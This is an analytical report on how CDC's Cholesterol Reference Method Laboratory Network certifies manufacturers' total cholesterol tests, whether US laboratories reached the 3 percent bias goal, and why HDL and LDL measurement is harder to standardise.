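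CDC adds a significance test, intended to fail a system only if its bias exceeds the goal by more than chance can explain. For this test, CDC assumes that every system has a CV of 3 percent, so that a very precise system doesn't fail over a trivial excess. The test probably fails very few systems that meet the other limits. With 20 results, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would fail a system only if its measured bias were above about 4.1 percent, and such a system would already fail the 3.3 percent limit.

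### How many specimens are enough?

The company measures 40 specimens twice each, but the reference laboratory calculates the bias from only 20 results. It uses the first reading of one specimen from each run. Specimens in the same run share a calibration, so a calibration error affects them all, and counting them as separate evidence would make the estimate look more certain than it is. The other measurements are used to detect outliers.

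Is 20 enough? The minimum of 23 fresh samples that Tetrault and colleagues gave for detecting a 3 percent bias fits the standard formula for comparing two methods that both scatter by 3 percent:

$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28) \times \text{CV}}{\text{bias}}\right)^2 = 2 \times \left(\frac{3.24 \times 3}{3}\right)^2 = 21$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 1.28 gives the 90 percent chance of detection. The chemists need two more samples because they have to estimate the scatter from the same data.

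The factor of 2 accounts for scatter from both methods. The Abell–Kendall method contributes very little when a member laboratory runs it, so a manufacturer's comparison needs only about 14 results for the same chance of detection. Twenty results are therefore enough to distinguish a system with a 3 percent bias from one with none.

Certification is harder because it requires determining whether the bias is above or below the limit. The table shows the chance that a system would meet the 3.3 percent limit on average bias, assuming that its single results scatter by 2 percent. The last column applies the same limit to the lighter test that CDC offers when a certificate is about to expire. CDC's *Total Cholesterol Recertification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) requires only 10 fresh specimens, in 10 runs.

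| True bias | Chance of passing with 20 results | Chance of passing with 10 results |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | 98% |
| 3% | 75% | 68% |
| 3.5% | 33% | 38% |
| 4% | 6% | 13% |
| 5% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A certificate is good evidence that a system's bias was below about 4 percent, and weaker evidence that it was below 3. A company whose system had a bias of 3.5 percent would have about a 70 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. But it has little reason to retry without correcting the bias, because each new comparison could cost $5,000 and the first one already shows roughly how far to move the calibrator's value. CDC recommends that companies freeze extra portions of each specimen so that they can measure them again after a correction.

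### One instrument, one reagent lot, one calibrator lot

Each certificate covers one model of instrument with one manufactured batch, or lot, of reagent and one lot of calibrator. The same instrument can therefore appear several times in CDC's *List of Analytical Systems & Reagents Certified for Total Cholesterol by Abell-Kendall* (2024). Hitachi's 7180 analyser has six entries, all dated 17 June 2022, because four companies sell reagents for it and two of them had two products tested. Abbott's Alinity analyser has two entries with different reagent and calibrator lots, one checked by the Rotterdam laboratory and the other by the Vancouver laboratory. A company also needs a separate certificate for each kind of blood sample. ACON, which sells small testing devices, has certificates for the same device with fingertip blood, whole blood, plasma and venous serum.

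This precision is justified because a change to any of the three parts can change the bias. But it also means that most results come from materials that no reference laboratory has tested, since a certificate lasts two years and a company probably sells several lots of reagent in that time. Myers and colleagues write that a comparison represents "only one point in time" and that manufacturers should keep later lots traceable through their own quality control. They encourage companies to have new lots certified whenever possible, but CDC requires a new full comparison only when a company substantially changes the instrument or the formula.

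To keep later lots accurate, a company can test each new lot on the frozen specimens left over from the comparison. These specimens have reference values, so the company can see whether its results have moved. This works only if the instrument reads frozen specimens as it reads fresh ones, and CDC has a separate protocol for testing that.

### What has changed since 2004

The 2004 protocol is still used for comparisons with the Abell–Kendall method, according to CDC's *Procedures for certification of CRMLN manufacturers*. One change is that CDC's own laboratory now evaluates both sets of results and issues the certificate. Under the 2004 protocol, the member that measured the specimens also analysed the data. The change seems an improvement, because members earn fees from the manufacturers whose products they test.

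CDC's 2022 protocol for the mass spectrometry method makes larger changes. Its main table of limits includes the 3.3 percent allowance, although CDC's general page for manufacturers still gives 3.0. It lowers the required r² to 0.95. It also limits total error to 8.9 percent; CDC previously calculated total error but did not use it in the certification decision. The new limit makes very little difference, because a system with a bias of 3.3 percent meets it with any CV up to about 2.9 percent, and the separate limit on the CV is 3 percent.

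The most important change is that specimens may now be frozen as well as fresh. In its answers to manufacturers' questions, CDC said it was critical that specimens be fresh because of matrix effects. Modern reagents may measure frozen serum as accurately as fresh. But if an instrument reads frozen serum 2 percent lower than fresh, a company that calibrates it on frozen specimens will make all patients' results on that instrument 2 percent too high, and the certificate will show no bias.

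### The worst case along the chain

A certified instrument can differ from the true value because of errors at three steps. A member may be 1 percent away from CDC, the instrument may be 3 percent away from the member, and CDC's method is about 1.5 percent above NIST's. If all three errors are in the upward direction, they add up to about 5.5 percent:

$$1 + 3 + 1.5 = 5.5 \text{ percent}$$

(Multiplying the errors, which is more exact, gives 5.6.) A patient with 230 mg/dL by NIST's method could get a result of 243.

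A certified instrument can read up to 5.5 percent above NIST's value but only 2.5 percent below it, because CDC's method always reads higher than NIST's. If the member and the instrument both read as low as the limits allow, the total is −1 − 3 + 1.5, or 2.5 percent too low.

For classifying patients, the relevant error is smaller. The cutoffs contain the same 1.5 percent error as CDC's method, so only the instrument's difference from that method matters. This is at most 4 percent in either direction, or 4.3 percent with the extra allowance. An instrument with a valid certificate could therefore report 240 for a person at 231 on CDC's scale. The national goal was for laboratories to be within 3 percent of the reference method, so the procedure can certify an instrument that misses the goal by about a percentage point.

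Such a case should be rare, because the member and the instrument would both have to be at their limits in the same direction. In the late 1990s, members were within 0.7 percent of CDC nine times out of ten. However, the sum leaves out the chance error in a comparison of 20 results and any change in the lots the company sells afterwards.

### Who applied, and who passed

GAO reports early pass rates for clinical laboratories rather than manufacturers. In 1991, 58 percent of the 170 applicants passed, and in 1992, 79 percent of 167 did.

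These figures come from an unrepresentative group of laboratories. CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Certification Program* explains that CDC developed this service particularly for laboratories whose systems had no manufacturer's certificate or combined parts from different companies. Such laboratories were more likely to have a calibration problem, so 58 percent probably understates how many American laboratories could have passed. The comparison was also small. In the 2004 version, a laboratory measures six specimens on three days, so a single bad calibration affects a third of its data, and some laboratories within the goal would fail by chance.

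The rise from 58 to 79 percent is too large to be chance. The laboratories may have improved, perhaps because manufacturers were correcting their calibrators at the time. Some of the 1992 applicants may also have failed in 1991, recalibrated and applied again, as the rules allowed.

Coverage of manufacturers' products was much wider. CDC officials told GAO that the network had certified an estimated 95 percent of the most common types of instrument system in American laboratories. In 2000, Myers and colleagues reported that nearly 95 percent of the participants in two large proficiency surveys used a certified type of system.

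Neither figure means that 95 percent of American cholesterol tests were accurate to within 3 percent. The surveys drew mainly on larger laboratories, while nearly 59 percent of the laboratories registered in 1993 were in doctors' offices, where small desktop analysers were common. Several of these analysers had biases well above 3 percent even in careful trials. The estimates are also based on the type of system, and a laboratory with a certified type may have had an uncertified reagent lot or a poorly maintained instrument.

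Manufacturers still take part. CDC's *List of CRMLN Certified Manufacturers* shows 34 certificates for total cholesterol in the 12 months before its 2024 edition, slightly above the five-year average of 30 a year. The number of companies can be smaller, because a company that tests one reagent on five analysers gets five certificates.

### The regulator's part

Certification has always been voluntary. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which cholesterol tests companies may sell in the United States. Under its usual route, a company must show that its device is accurate, safe, effective and "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA considers, among other evidence, how the device performs on 40 normal and 40 abnormal specimens.

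Showing that a new analyser is equivalent to an older one is a poor check on bias, because the two will agree closely if both read 6 percent high. A comparison with the reference method would reveal the error in both. FDA officials told GAO that they asked manufacturers of cholesterol devices for this comparison. They did not formally require traceability, because some devices already on the market had not established it.

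FDA did not turn its request into a rule. CDC's *Cardiovascular Disease*, a web summary from 2004, says FDA "now requests" that all devices for total, HDL and LDL cholesterol have the network's certificate. CDC's *Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network*, a page last reviewed in September 2007, says FDA "encourages" manufacturers to certify their products. The change in wording may reflect a softer policy or only a different writer at CDC.

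Companies had other reasons to apply. CDC tells them that a certificate makes it easier to get FDA clearance, and that many clinical laboratories rely on manufacturers to keep their methods certified. CDC also publishes a list of certified systems, and a company drops off it if its certificate expires. For a large manufacturer, $5,000 is little to pay to stay on the list. A cheap test, a public list and a regulator that favoured certified products together seem to have brought in most of the important companies without a legal requirement.

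### What a certificate leaves out

CDC designed the protocol to verify "the calibration, not the robustness" of a system. A robust system would also give accurate results for unusual patients and under poor conditions, but the protocol tests neither. The company has to leave out any sample that its own instructions exclude. It also has to leave out serum from people with jaundice or very high triglycerides, another blood fat, and serum stained by burst red cells, if these are known to interfere with its instrument. The instrument has to be "in peak operating condition", and if something goes wrong during a run, the company fixes the fault and measures the specimens again.

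These rules are reasonable for a test of calibration, because a broken pump or a jaundiced patient's sample would obscure the calibration error that the company needs to correct. But a system can pass under them and still misread serum from a patient with liver disease.

CDC representatives also warned GAO that the reference laboratories test only a system's potential to meet the national goals, and that an analyser will not give consistently accurate results if its owner doesn't maintain it properly. The manufacturer's certificate remains valid even if a hospital stores its reagents badly, enters the wrong calibrator value or ignores a control that has drifted. CDC therefore recommends that even laboratories with a certified system split samples with a member of the network to verify their results.

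## Did the bias of US laboratories fall below three percent, and why?

The evidence on whether laboratories met the 3 percent goal in everyday work is much better for large laboratories than for small ones. By the early 1990s, the larger laboratories' errors averaged out to almost zero, and about six in ten of these laboratories were individually within 3 percent of the reference method. Later surveys suggest this share has grown. Nobody has shown the same for doctors' offices and health fairs, where some small analysers were 5 to 10 percent off. Laboratories also came to agree much more closely with one another, but nearly all of the recorded improvement came before CDC founded its network.

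### Forty years of falling scatter

GAO took the longest record of laboratory performance from the Laboratory Standardization Panel's two reports. This record gives the CV among laboratories in CAP's surveys, which measures how much different laboratories' results on the same sample vary.

| Year | Scatter among laboratories | Average fall per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 23.7% | – |
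| 1969 | 18.5% | 0.3 points |
| 1980 | 11.1% | 0.7 points |
| 1983 | 6.4% | 1.6 points |
| 1986 | 6.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1990 | 5.5–7.2% | None clear |

If the laboratories were right on average, about a third of them in 1949 would have reported a sample with a true value of 240 mg/dL as below 183 or above 297. In 1986, about a third would have reported it as below 225 or above 255.

These figures measure how closely laboratories agreed with one another, so they don't reveal an error that all laboratories shared. If every laboratory had read exactly 10 percent high, that bias would have added nothing to the scatter. The figures therefore can't show that bias fell below 3 percent. They can show when most laboratories could not have met that goal, because results that differ by 20 percent can't all be close to the reference method.

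The figures from the 1980s and 1990 also make laboratories look worse than they were, since CAP's samples were processed and each make of instrument misread them in its own way. It is possible to estimate by how much. The matrix biases that the VA measured on CAP's 1990 samples, weighted by the number of laboratories using each instrument, have a standard deviation of about 4.3 percent. Removing that from the middle of the 1990 range leaves

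$$\sqrt{6.35^2 - 4.3^2} = 4.7 \text{ percent}$$

CAP and CDC found a scatter of 4.6 percent when they sent laboratories freshly frozen serum. The match is partly luck, because the VA's hospitals used a different mix of instruments from the rest of the country. But it suggests that results on patients' serum agreed noticeably better than the survey figures imply. The levelling-off after 1983 may also be partly an artefact, because once the samples contributed about 4 points of scatter, further improvement in the laboratories would hardly have changed the total.

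### How many laboratories were within three percent

The panel set the 3 percent limits knowing that good instruments could meet them. In *Testing Cholesterol Accuracy* (1988), Koch, Hassemer and colleagues measured patients' serum by the Abell–Kendall method and on several common enzymatic analysers, each run exactly as its manufacturer instructed. Four analysers, the DuPont aca, Kodak Ektachem, Hitachi 737 and Cobas FARA, gave acceptable results, and Koch and colleagues concluded that these could meet the 3 percent goals.

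That test used careful operators. In the CAP–CDC study, published five years later, ordinary laboratories using the DuPont aca averaged 1.2 percent low, and those using the Hitachi 737 or its sister model averaged 1.8 percent high, both within the goal. The 39 laboratories with large Ektachem models averaged 4.9 percent low. Freezing the serum may have caused some of that bias, but an instrument that passed in 1988 still did not guarantee accurate results in ordinary laboratories.

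A local survey from about the same time was more discouraging. *Interlaboratory proficiency survey of cholesterol and high-density lipoprotein cholesterol measurement* compared nine clinical laboratories with the Northwest Lipid Research Center, a specialist laboratory. Six of the nine were more than 3 percent off between 200 and 240 mg/dL, the range in which doctors make their decisions. Only 81 percent of the cholesterol results came within 9 percent of the centre's value. This was no better than in earlier surveys, although the laboratories' cholesterol workload had risen by 79 percent. The samples were frozen plasma, so matrix effects may account for some of the errors. Nine laboratories are also too few to represent the country.

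The best direct count comes from the VA's standardisation programme. GAO reported that 63.2 percent of the 174 participating clinics and laboratories had an overall bias of 3 percent or less, and 87 percent had a bias of 5 percent or less. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.3 percent fits both numbers almost exactly.

The CAP–CDC results point to a similar figure. If random scatter within each laboratory was about 3 percent, the 4.6 percent total leaves about 3.5 percent for differences in bias between laboratories, which would put about 61 percent of them within the goal. Because the two estimates come from different laboratories and different methods, "about six in ten" seems a fair description of larger laboratories in the early 1990s. Both groups were better than average in one respect, since the VA's laboratories had joined a programme for improving accuracy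 and CAP and CDC had excluded laboratories with very poor results.

*The accuracy of laboratory measurements in clinical chemistry* (Ross, Miller and colleagues, 1998) used a sample of fresh frozen serum from CAP's 1994 survey to study 11 routine blood tests. It found a calibration bias in 73 percent of 180 groups of laboratories, each using a single method. A large survey can detect a bias too small to matter to a patient, so some of these groups may have been within a limit like 3 percent. The 73 percent also combines all 11 tests, so it is weak evidence about cholesterol in particular.

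Their breakdown of the disagreement among laboratories is more useful. After they removed matrix effects, 48 percent of the variance came from calibration differences between groups, and 31 percent from calibration differences between laboratories within a group. Random error within a run contributed 14 percent, and peculiarities of the specimens contributed 7 percent. So for a typical blood test in 1994, about four fifths of the disagreement came from calibration. A manufacturer could correct the larger part by changing the value of its calibrator, but each laboratory had to correct its own share of the 31 percent.

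By 2012 the results for cholesterol were better. The College of American Pathologists graded the nine main systems in its accuracy-based survey by total error (bias plus twice the CV). Most scored between 3 and 6 percent. None scored below 3, although two came close, and several appeared less accurate than the rest. The grades don't give bias separately, but a system with a total error under 6 percent can only have a bias above 3 percent if its CV is under 1.5 percent, so most of the nine probably met the bias goal.

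The most detailed recent figures are in the College of American Pathologists' *Educational Discussion* (2018), by CDC's Hubert Vesper. About 150 laboratories measured three samples between 199 and 210 mg/dL, close to the 200 cutoff.

| Sample's reference value | Average bias | Scatter among laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 207.3 mg/dL | −1.2% | 2.5% |
| 209.4 mg/dL | −1.7% | 4.1% |
| 199.8 mg/dL | −1.7% | 3.0% |
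| All three | −1.5% | 3.3% |

Vesper judged both the bias and the imprecision to be well within the 3 percent limits. The average bias was well within its limit, but the scatter exceeded 3 percent on two of the three samples. The survey's scatter includes differences in calibration between laboratories, whereas the imprecision limit applies to repeated results from one laboratory, so the laboratories' imprecision may well have met the goal.

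Even with an average bias of 1.5 percent, individual laboratories could again have exceeded the limit. If each laboratory had a CV of 2 percent, the combined figures imply that about two thirds had a bias within 3 percent, and the sample with the least scatter implies that nearly nine in ten did. A laboratory's calibration hardly changes between vials, so some of the extra scatter on the other two samples probably came from handling mistakes and stray results, which Vesper had not yet removed when he calculated the figures. The true share was therefore probably nearer the higher estimate.

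The average bias of −1.5 percent is also close to the gap between CDC's two reference methods, which might explain it. If the Abell–Kendall method set the samples' values, American laboratories were on average almost exactly right by mass spectrometry. If mass spectrometry set them, the laboratories were about 3 percent below the Abell–Kendall scale, on which the old cutoffs are based. Vesper's discussion doesn't specify which reference method assigned the values.

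Laboratories that CDC supervised directly had met the goal decades earlier. *Low birth weight and longitudinal trends of cardiovascular risk factor variables*, from the Bogalusa Heart Study of children and young adults, describes a research laboratory that CDC had monitored since 1973. Its average bias on CDC's control samples ranged from −0.1 to −1.6 mg/dL across rounds of the study, which is less than 1 percent at a level of 200 mg/dL. The errors showed no trend, even though the laboratory changed from chemical to enzymatic measurement after 1986, using an Abbott VP. The 19 ordinary laboratories that used the same model in the CAP–CDC study averaged 3.2 percent low.

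### Small analysers

Desk-top analysers did worse than laboratories with trained staff and large machines, even under good conditions. GAO found 13 recent studies of them and relied mainly on two that compared several devices. In the trial by Kaufman and colleagues, which had already shown the DuPont Analyst to be far less accurate than the Abbott Vision, the five devices performed as follows.

| Analyser | Bias at 200 mg/dL | Bias at 240 mg/dL | CV | Patients placed in the right class |
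|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott Vision | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 94% |
| Kodak Ektachem DT-60 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Boehringer Mannheim Reflotron | 6.3% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 83% |
| Ames Seralyzer | 9.8% | 9.7% | 10.2% | 75% |
| DuPont Analyst | 9.7% | 10.4% | 2.6% | 74% |

The last two rows show how much damage bias does. The Seralyzer and the Analyst had nearly the same bias, and the Analyst's readings were about four times as consistent, yet it put no more patients in the right class. The Reflotron had the worst CV of all and still did better than either. (Its CV may reflect a few wild readings, because scatter that large in every result should have misclassified more people.)

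The Vision's good result did not hold for every kind of sample. Miller and colleagues tested five devices in 1993 under the conditions of a screening programme, and none met the panel's goals for both bias and precision. The Vision was 3.6 percent high on plasma, the liquid part of unclotted blood, and 8.4 percent high on finger-prick blood, where it put 18 percent of people in too high a class. The QuickRead was within 2 percent on plasma but 18.4 percent high on finger-prick blood, where it put more than a third of people in too high a class. The Liposcan put more than a third of people in too low a class.

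The studies GAO reviewed disagree on whether cholesterol readings are higher or lower in fingertip blood than in blood from a vein. One large study found fingertip readings about 7 percent higher on the same analyser, while others found them lower, depending on the device and on how the operator took the blood. A machine moved between shopping malls is also subject to heat, damp and untrained operators, which a controlled trial leaves out.

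A small average bias can hide large errors in individual results, as it did with a home cholesterol test called the AccuMeter. McKenney and Miller compared the test with a laboratory standardised to CDC's method on samples from 100 patients, and its average bias was under 3 percent. But its average error, ignoring direction, was over 5 percent, and 18 to 20 percent of results missed the reference value by more than 8.9 percent, the panel's limit on total error. About one device in 20 gave no reading. The FDA had let the company sell the AccuMeter as equivalent to a device already on the market, although the AccuMeter did not meet the panel's standards.

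The accuracy of ordinary doctors' offices is less certain. In October 1988, Erickson, Driscoll and colleagues sent one sample each to the offices of family doctors in Iowa, and 122 replied (*Factors Related to Accuracy in Office Cholesterol Testing*, 1991). Of these, 52 percent came within 5 percent of the assigned value, 80 percent within 10 percent and 93 percent within 15 percent. Those results would fit a scatter of 7 to 8 percent, not much worse than the 6.2 percent among CAP's mostly larger laboratories in 1986. The comparison is rough because each office tested only one vial, which makes it impossible to separate random error from calibration bias, and because the vials contained processed serum whose assigned value was certain only to within 3.7 percent.

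When Erickson and colleagues asked doctors how much error was acceptable in a cholesterol test, the most common answer was 10 percent. Offices that did more tests, took part in an outside survey or owned an expensive instrument were more accurate. Among offices whose analyser cost more than $7,500, 92 percent came within 10 percent, compared with 73 percent of those with a cheaper one. The same offices tended to have all three advantages, and there were too few offices to separate the effects.

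### The 90 percent target

In 1994 GAO concluded that nobody could know whether the country's laboratories had met, or even could meet, the accuracy goals, because no one had done an overall evaluation. It repeated this in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in February 1995. The surveys covered mostly hospital laboratories, and very few laboratories applied to be compared with the reference network.

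The Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, told GAO that accuracy across the country was better than the draft report suggested, but agreed that laboratories needed better materials for checking accuracy. The draft had also recommended a study of whether measurement errors were putting patients in the wrong class. The department objected that enough was already known, and GAO withdrew the recommendation because CDC and the National Institutes of Health were evaluating laboratories' performance.

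The national target for 2000, which CDC was still citing in 1994, required such an evaluation. The *Healthy People 2000 Midcourse Review and 1995 Revisions* lists the objective and says that two others in the heart disease chapter lacked tracking data, which suggests that officials had some data for this one. It is unclear whether laboratories reached 90 percent by the deadline.

If laboratories' biases are centred on zero, the standard deviation of those biases has to be about 1.8 percent for 90 percent of laboratories to be within 3 percent. In the VA's programme it was about 3.3 percent, so the differences between laboratories had to fall by almost half within a few years. CAP's 2018 results suggest that laboratories in a voluntary accuracy survey may not have approached 90 percent until two decades later.

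The answer also depends on what officials counted. The target would look comfortably met if they counted laboratories that used a certified type of instrument, but the share of laboratories with bias below three percent would almost certainly have been lower if they tested each laboratory's own results on fresh serum.

### What brought the laboratories together before 1989

The scatter fell fastest between 1980 and 1983, from 11.1 percent to 6.4 percent. The National Cholesterol Education Program began in 1985, the reference network in 1989, and inspections under the 1988 laboratory law in 1992, all too late to have caused that drop. Of the 17.5-point fall between 1949 and 1986, 17.3 points had occurred by 1983.

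GAO gives no reason for the sudden fall, but the small improvement within individual laboratories, from a CV of 4.1 percent in 1975 to 3.5 percent in 1985, narrows the possibilities. Compared as squares, it amounts to very little:

$$\frac{4.1^2 - 3.5^2}{11.1^2 - 6.4^2} = \frac{4.6}{82.3} = 0.06$$

Even if all ten years' improvement in laboratories' consistency had happened between 1980 and 1983, it would explain only about 6 percent of the fall. The rest must have come from laboratories' averages moving closer together, because their biases either became smaller or became more alike.

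Enzymatic reagents, which spread after 1974, are the most plausible cause. Before them, laboratories used various strong-acid colour reactions, with or without an extraction step, and each reaction was affected by different substances in serum besides cholesterol. Switching to a shared chemistry would have removed many of these differences, whether or not laboratories compared their results with CDC's. But GAO does not report how many laboratories changed reagents in those three years, so the timing is uncertain. The Bogalusa laboratory, which had CDC's support, did not change until after 1986.

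Automation probably helped in a similar way. Steadier pipetting by machines mattered little in the surveys, since consistency within laboratories improved only slightly. But a machine also fixes the temperature, timing and amount of reagent for everybody who buys it, so it replaces many local versions of a method with one. That would bring laboratories' averages together. It would also make any error built into the machine common to all its owners, as later happened with the AM Perspective.

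Calibration could have accounted for much of the improvement without any change in chemistry. In the Netherlands, Boerma and colleagues cut the spread among laboratories by at least half just by recalculating their results with shared calibrators. The American fall, from 11.1 to 6.4 percent, was slightly smaller. As far as is known, American laboratories didn't adopt a common calibrator in 1980, but manufacturers may have improved theirs.

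Government chemists were also working on accuracy before the network existed, though it is hard to connect their work to the survey results. CDC's Lipid Standardization Program served mainly research laboratories, which were few compared with the thousands in CAP's survey. The National Bureau of Standards also worked with CAP, in what *The Development of Definitive Methods for Organic Serum Constituents* (Welch, Cohen and colleagues, 1988) describes as a long-running programme to give serum pools reliable values that could pass accuracy on to routine laboratories. Manufacturers could have used these values to correct their products, which would have been the quickest way for a few federal chemists to affect thousands of hospitals.

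A change in the survey could also explain the fall in the CV from 1980 to 1983, because a few gross mistakes can raise a CV a lot. Suppose the results from 95 percent of laboratories have a CV of 6 percent, and the other 5 percent of laboratories are off by 40 percent, half of them too high and half too low. The CV of all the results is then 10.7 percent, but it falls to 6 percent if the organisers discard the gross mistakes before calculating it. A new rule for outliers, or a different kind of sample, could therefore produce a fall about as large as the observed one with no change in any laboratory. There is no evidence that this happened, but the series has too few points to rule it out.

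### What changed after 1989

The network could have affected only later results, and the survey series ends in 1990. The closest comparison is between the CAP–CDC study and CAP's 2018 survey, because both used serum that behaves much like a patient's. Scatter among laboratories fell from 4.6 to 3.3 percent. In the older study, instrument groups ranged from 5.6 percent too low to 6.3 percent too high. By 2018 Vesper could write that the distribution of biases for total cholesterol was similar across manufacturers.

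We would expect the network to produce this pattern, because correcting manufacturers' calibrators removes differences between types of instrument. The network also reached nearly all the common types, so its work could plausibly have affected the results of a national survey.

Manufacturers consolidated in the same period, which would have had a similar effect, because a few large companies have fewer calibrations to get right and more money to spend on each. In the CAP–CDC study, the four largest brands of instrument accounted for about 46 percent of the laboratories that GAO lists. In the 2018 survey, Abbott, Beckman, Roche and Siemens supplied at least 81 percent of the laboratories, judging by the results for HDL. But 45 companies were still selling cholesterol systems in 1994, so consolidation can't explain the fall in bias in the early 1980s.

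The 1988 laboratory law probably did less for bias than either of these. An instrument with a bias of 6 percent could easily have passed its limit of 10 percent on test samples, and the surveys used to enforce it came to compare laboratories with other users of the same method. The law may have helped small laboratories catch large mistakes. In Iowa, 89 percent of doctors' offices that took part in an outside survey came within 10 percent, against 71 percent of those that did not. Erickson and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested more directly whether taking part helped. One followed doctors' offices for 15 months and found no improvement. The other found that offices improved when they had to take part as one element of a wider quality programme.

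British laboratories, which had neither the American law nor the American education programme, offer a partial check. The UK Kidney Association reproduces figures from the British quality scheme for 1998, when 504 laboratories had a scatter of 4.0 percent on cholesterol. That was at least as good as the American result on frozen serum a few years before. Other British blood tests had similar scatter, at 3.0 percent for creatinine, 3.1 for calcium, 4.1 for urea and 4.6 for albumin. If special attention to cholesterol had been the main reason for agreement, cholesterol should have had clearly less scatter than the other tests, and it did not.

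The comparison suggests that laboratories agree most likely because automated chemistry improved generally, and that the network's narrower contribution was to keep their shared results close to the reference method. The network may also have helped the British laboratories. A Scottish laboratory belonged to it in 1994, and British hospitals bought from some of the same companies, so they may have benefited from corrections made for the American market. The comparison is also limited because some substances are harder to measure than others, and because scatter doesn't show whether the British laboratories were on CDC's scale, which was the network's main purpose.

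Direct evidence would come from measuring the bias of each type of instrument just before its first certification and again a few years later, alongside similar instruments that never took part. Nearly every major manufacturer joined, so few such instruments were left to compare.

### What the programmes were worth

When CDC's programmes were at risk of losing their funding, Hoerger and colleagues tried to estimate their value. They linked the measurement programmes to deaths from heart disease by multiplying three numbers.

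They began with an earlier estimate that lower cholesterol and the use of statins, the main cholesterol-lowering drugs, had saved 1,351,225 years of life among Americans in the year 2000, compared with what would have happened at 1980's death rates. They then assumed that some percentage of those years was due to CDC's programmes. Finally they assigned a dollar value to a year of life. With a share of 5 percent and $113,000 a year, the calculation is

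$$1{,}351{,}225 \times 0.05 \times \$113{,}000 = \$7.6 \text{ billion}$$

With a share of 0.5 percent and $50,000 per year of life, the estimated benefit is $338 million, while the programmes cost $1.7 million a year. Hoerger and colleagues also tried $300,000 per year of life, based on the Environmental Protection Agency's figures, which gives about $20 billion with the 5 percent share.

The estimates depend on this percentage, which came from the opinions of four experts. One worked in a university hospital, two in private laboratories and one at the National Institutes of Health. Hoerger and colleagues told them how far deaths had fallen and how much of the fall was due to lower cholesterol, then asked how much of the reduction in cholesterol they would credit to standardisation. The answers ranged from 2 or 3 percent to more than 50, with a median of 5, and the experts said it was hard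 to estimate. Hoerger and colleagues chose the 0.5 percent behind the lower figure themselves, to be cautious, and it is lower than any of the experts' answers.

In addition, the lives saved in 2000 resulted from two decades of change, but the cost is for a single year. Twenty years at $1.7 million a year would cost $34 million, still only a tenth of the lowest benefit in the study.

This doesn't change the conclusion that the programmes were worth their cost, because they were so cheap. At $50,000 for a year of life, they needed to save only 34 years of life annually to pay for themselves, or 0.0025 percent of the total. A common scale for heart research could easily have contributed at least that much.

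The study is much weaker as evidence about bias, because its calculation includes no measure of laboratory accuracy. If the experts had given the same answers, the estimate would have been the same whether laboratories were within 1 percent of the reference method or 10 percent away from it. Hoerger and colleagues also credit the programmes with a share of gains since 1980, nine years before the network existed, although the older Lipid Standardization Program was running throughout. They accept that ending the programmes would probably not return laboratories to the bias of 1980, so continuing them is worth less than having had them. They suggest that if ending the programmes would lose a tenth of the benefit, the programmes would still easily cover their cost.

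Hoerger and colleagues cite a study of calcium tests that took a more informative approach. It began with systematic errors in the test and estimated that the extra follow-up examinations those errors caused could cost $60 million to $199 million a year.

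## Why did the same approach work less well for HDL and LDL cholesterol?

CDC's network also certifies tests for HDL and LDL cholesterol, using much the same protocol as for total cholesterol, but laboratories agree less well on HDL and LDL. American laboratories in the 2018 survey had a scatter of 3.3 percent for total cholesterol. *Harmonisation of Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Results Obtained with Different Direct Methods* (Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska, 2025) found a median scatter of 8.7 percent for LDL cholesterol in an international survey from 2020 to 2025.

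Total cholesterol is the amount of one molecule in serum, while LDL cholesterol is only the portion carried in one class of particle. These classes have no sharp boundaries, so someone has to decide where LDL begins. Very-low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), for example, carries triglycerides from the liver. As it loses them, it becomes smaller and denser, passes through an intermediate stage, and may end as LDL. NIST can sell pure cholesterol, but there is no pure "LDL cholesterol" to weigh out, so the procedure that separates the particles also defines the quantity.

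### The reference procedures

In beta-quantification, CDC's reference procedure for LDL, the chemist first spins the serum in an ultracentrifuge. VLDL floats to the top, together with chylomicrons, the large particles that carry fat from a meal. LDL and HDL sink. The chemist discards the top layer and adds heparin and manganese to part of the bottom layer. These clump together particles that carry apolipoprotein B, a protein that LDL has and HDL lacks, and the clumps settle out. The chemist then uses the Abell–Kendall method to measure the cholesterol in the untreated bottom layer and in the liquid left after the clumping.

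If the bottom layer has 190 mg/dL of cholesterol and the remaining liquid has 50, HDL cholesterol is 50 and LDL cholesterol is 190 − 50 = 140. Even HDL measurement requires the spinning because heparin and manganese do not always remove every particle with apolipoprotein B, especially when triglycerides are very high (Schaefer, Otokozawa and colleagues, 2011, *Limitations of Direct Methods and the Reference Method for Measuring HDL*).

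LDL is calculated by subtracting one measurement from another, which makes it less certain than a total cholesterol result. If each measurement scatters by 1 percent, the errors are 1.9 and 0.5 mg/dL, which combine to about 2.0 mg/dL, or 1.4 percent of an LDL value of 140 mg/dL. CDC therefore lets network members differ from its LDL value by up to 2 percent, compared with 1 percent for total cholesterol, and allows a CV of up to 1.5 percent for LDL.

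The procedure also counts some cholesterol from particles that are not strictly LDL. According to CDC's *LDL Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2023), the education program's definition includes the intermediate particles and lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. *Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Gymnastics* (2024) warns that many routine tests give falsely high LDL results because they do not distinguish lipoprotein(a) from LDL, but those results are correct under the official definition. The program's experts kept the definition so that results would stay comparable with older studies, and CDC had kept the Abell–Kendall scale for the same reason.

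The work is slow and the samples are hard to supply. Each specimen needs 11 mL of serum, compared with 1.5 mL for total cholesterol. The reference laboratory cannot use frozen serum, so each shipment must arrive within a day of collection. A comparison of 40 specimens costs a manufacturer $7,000.

### Wider goals

A working group of the National Cholesterol Education Program published goals for the two fractions in 1995.

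| Test | Bias | CV | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | 3% | 3% | 8.9% |
| LDL cholesterol | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| HDL cholesterol | 5% | 4% | 13% |

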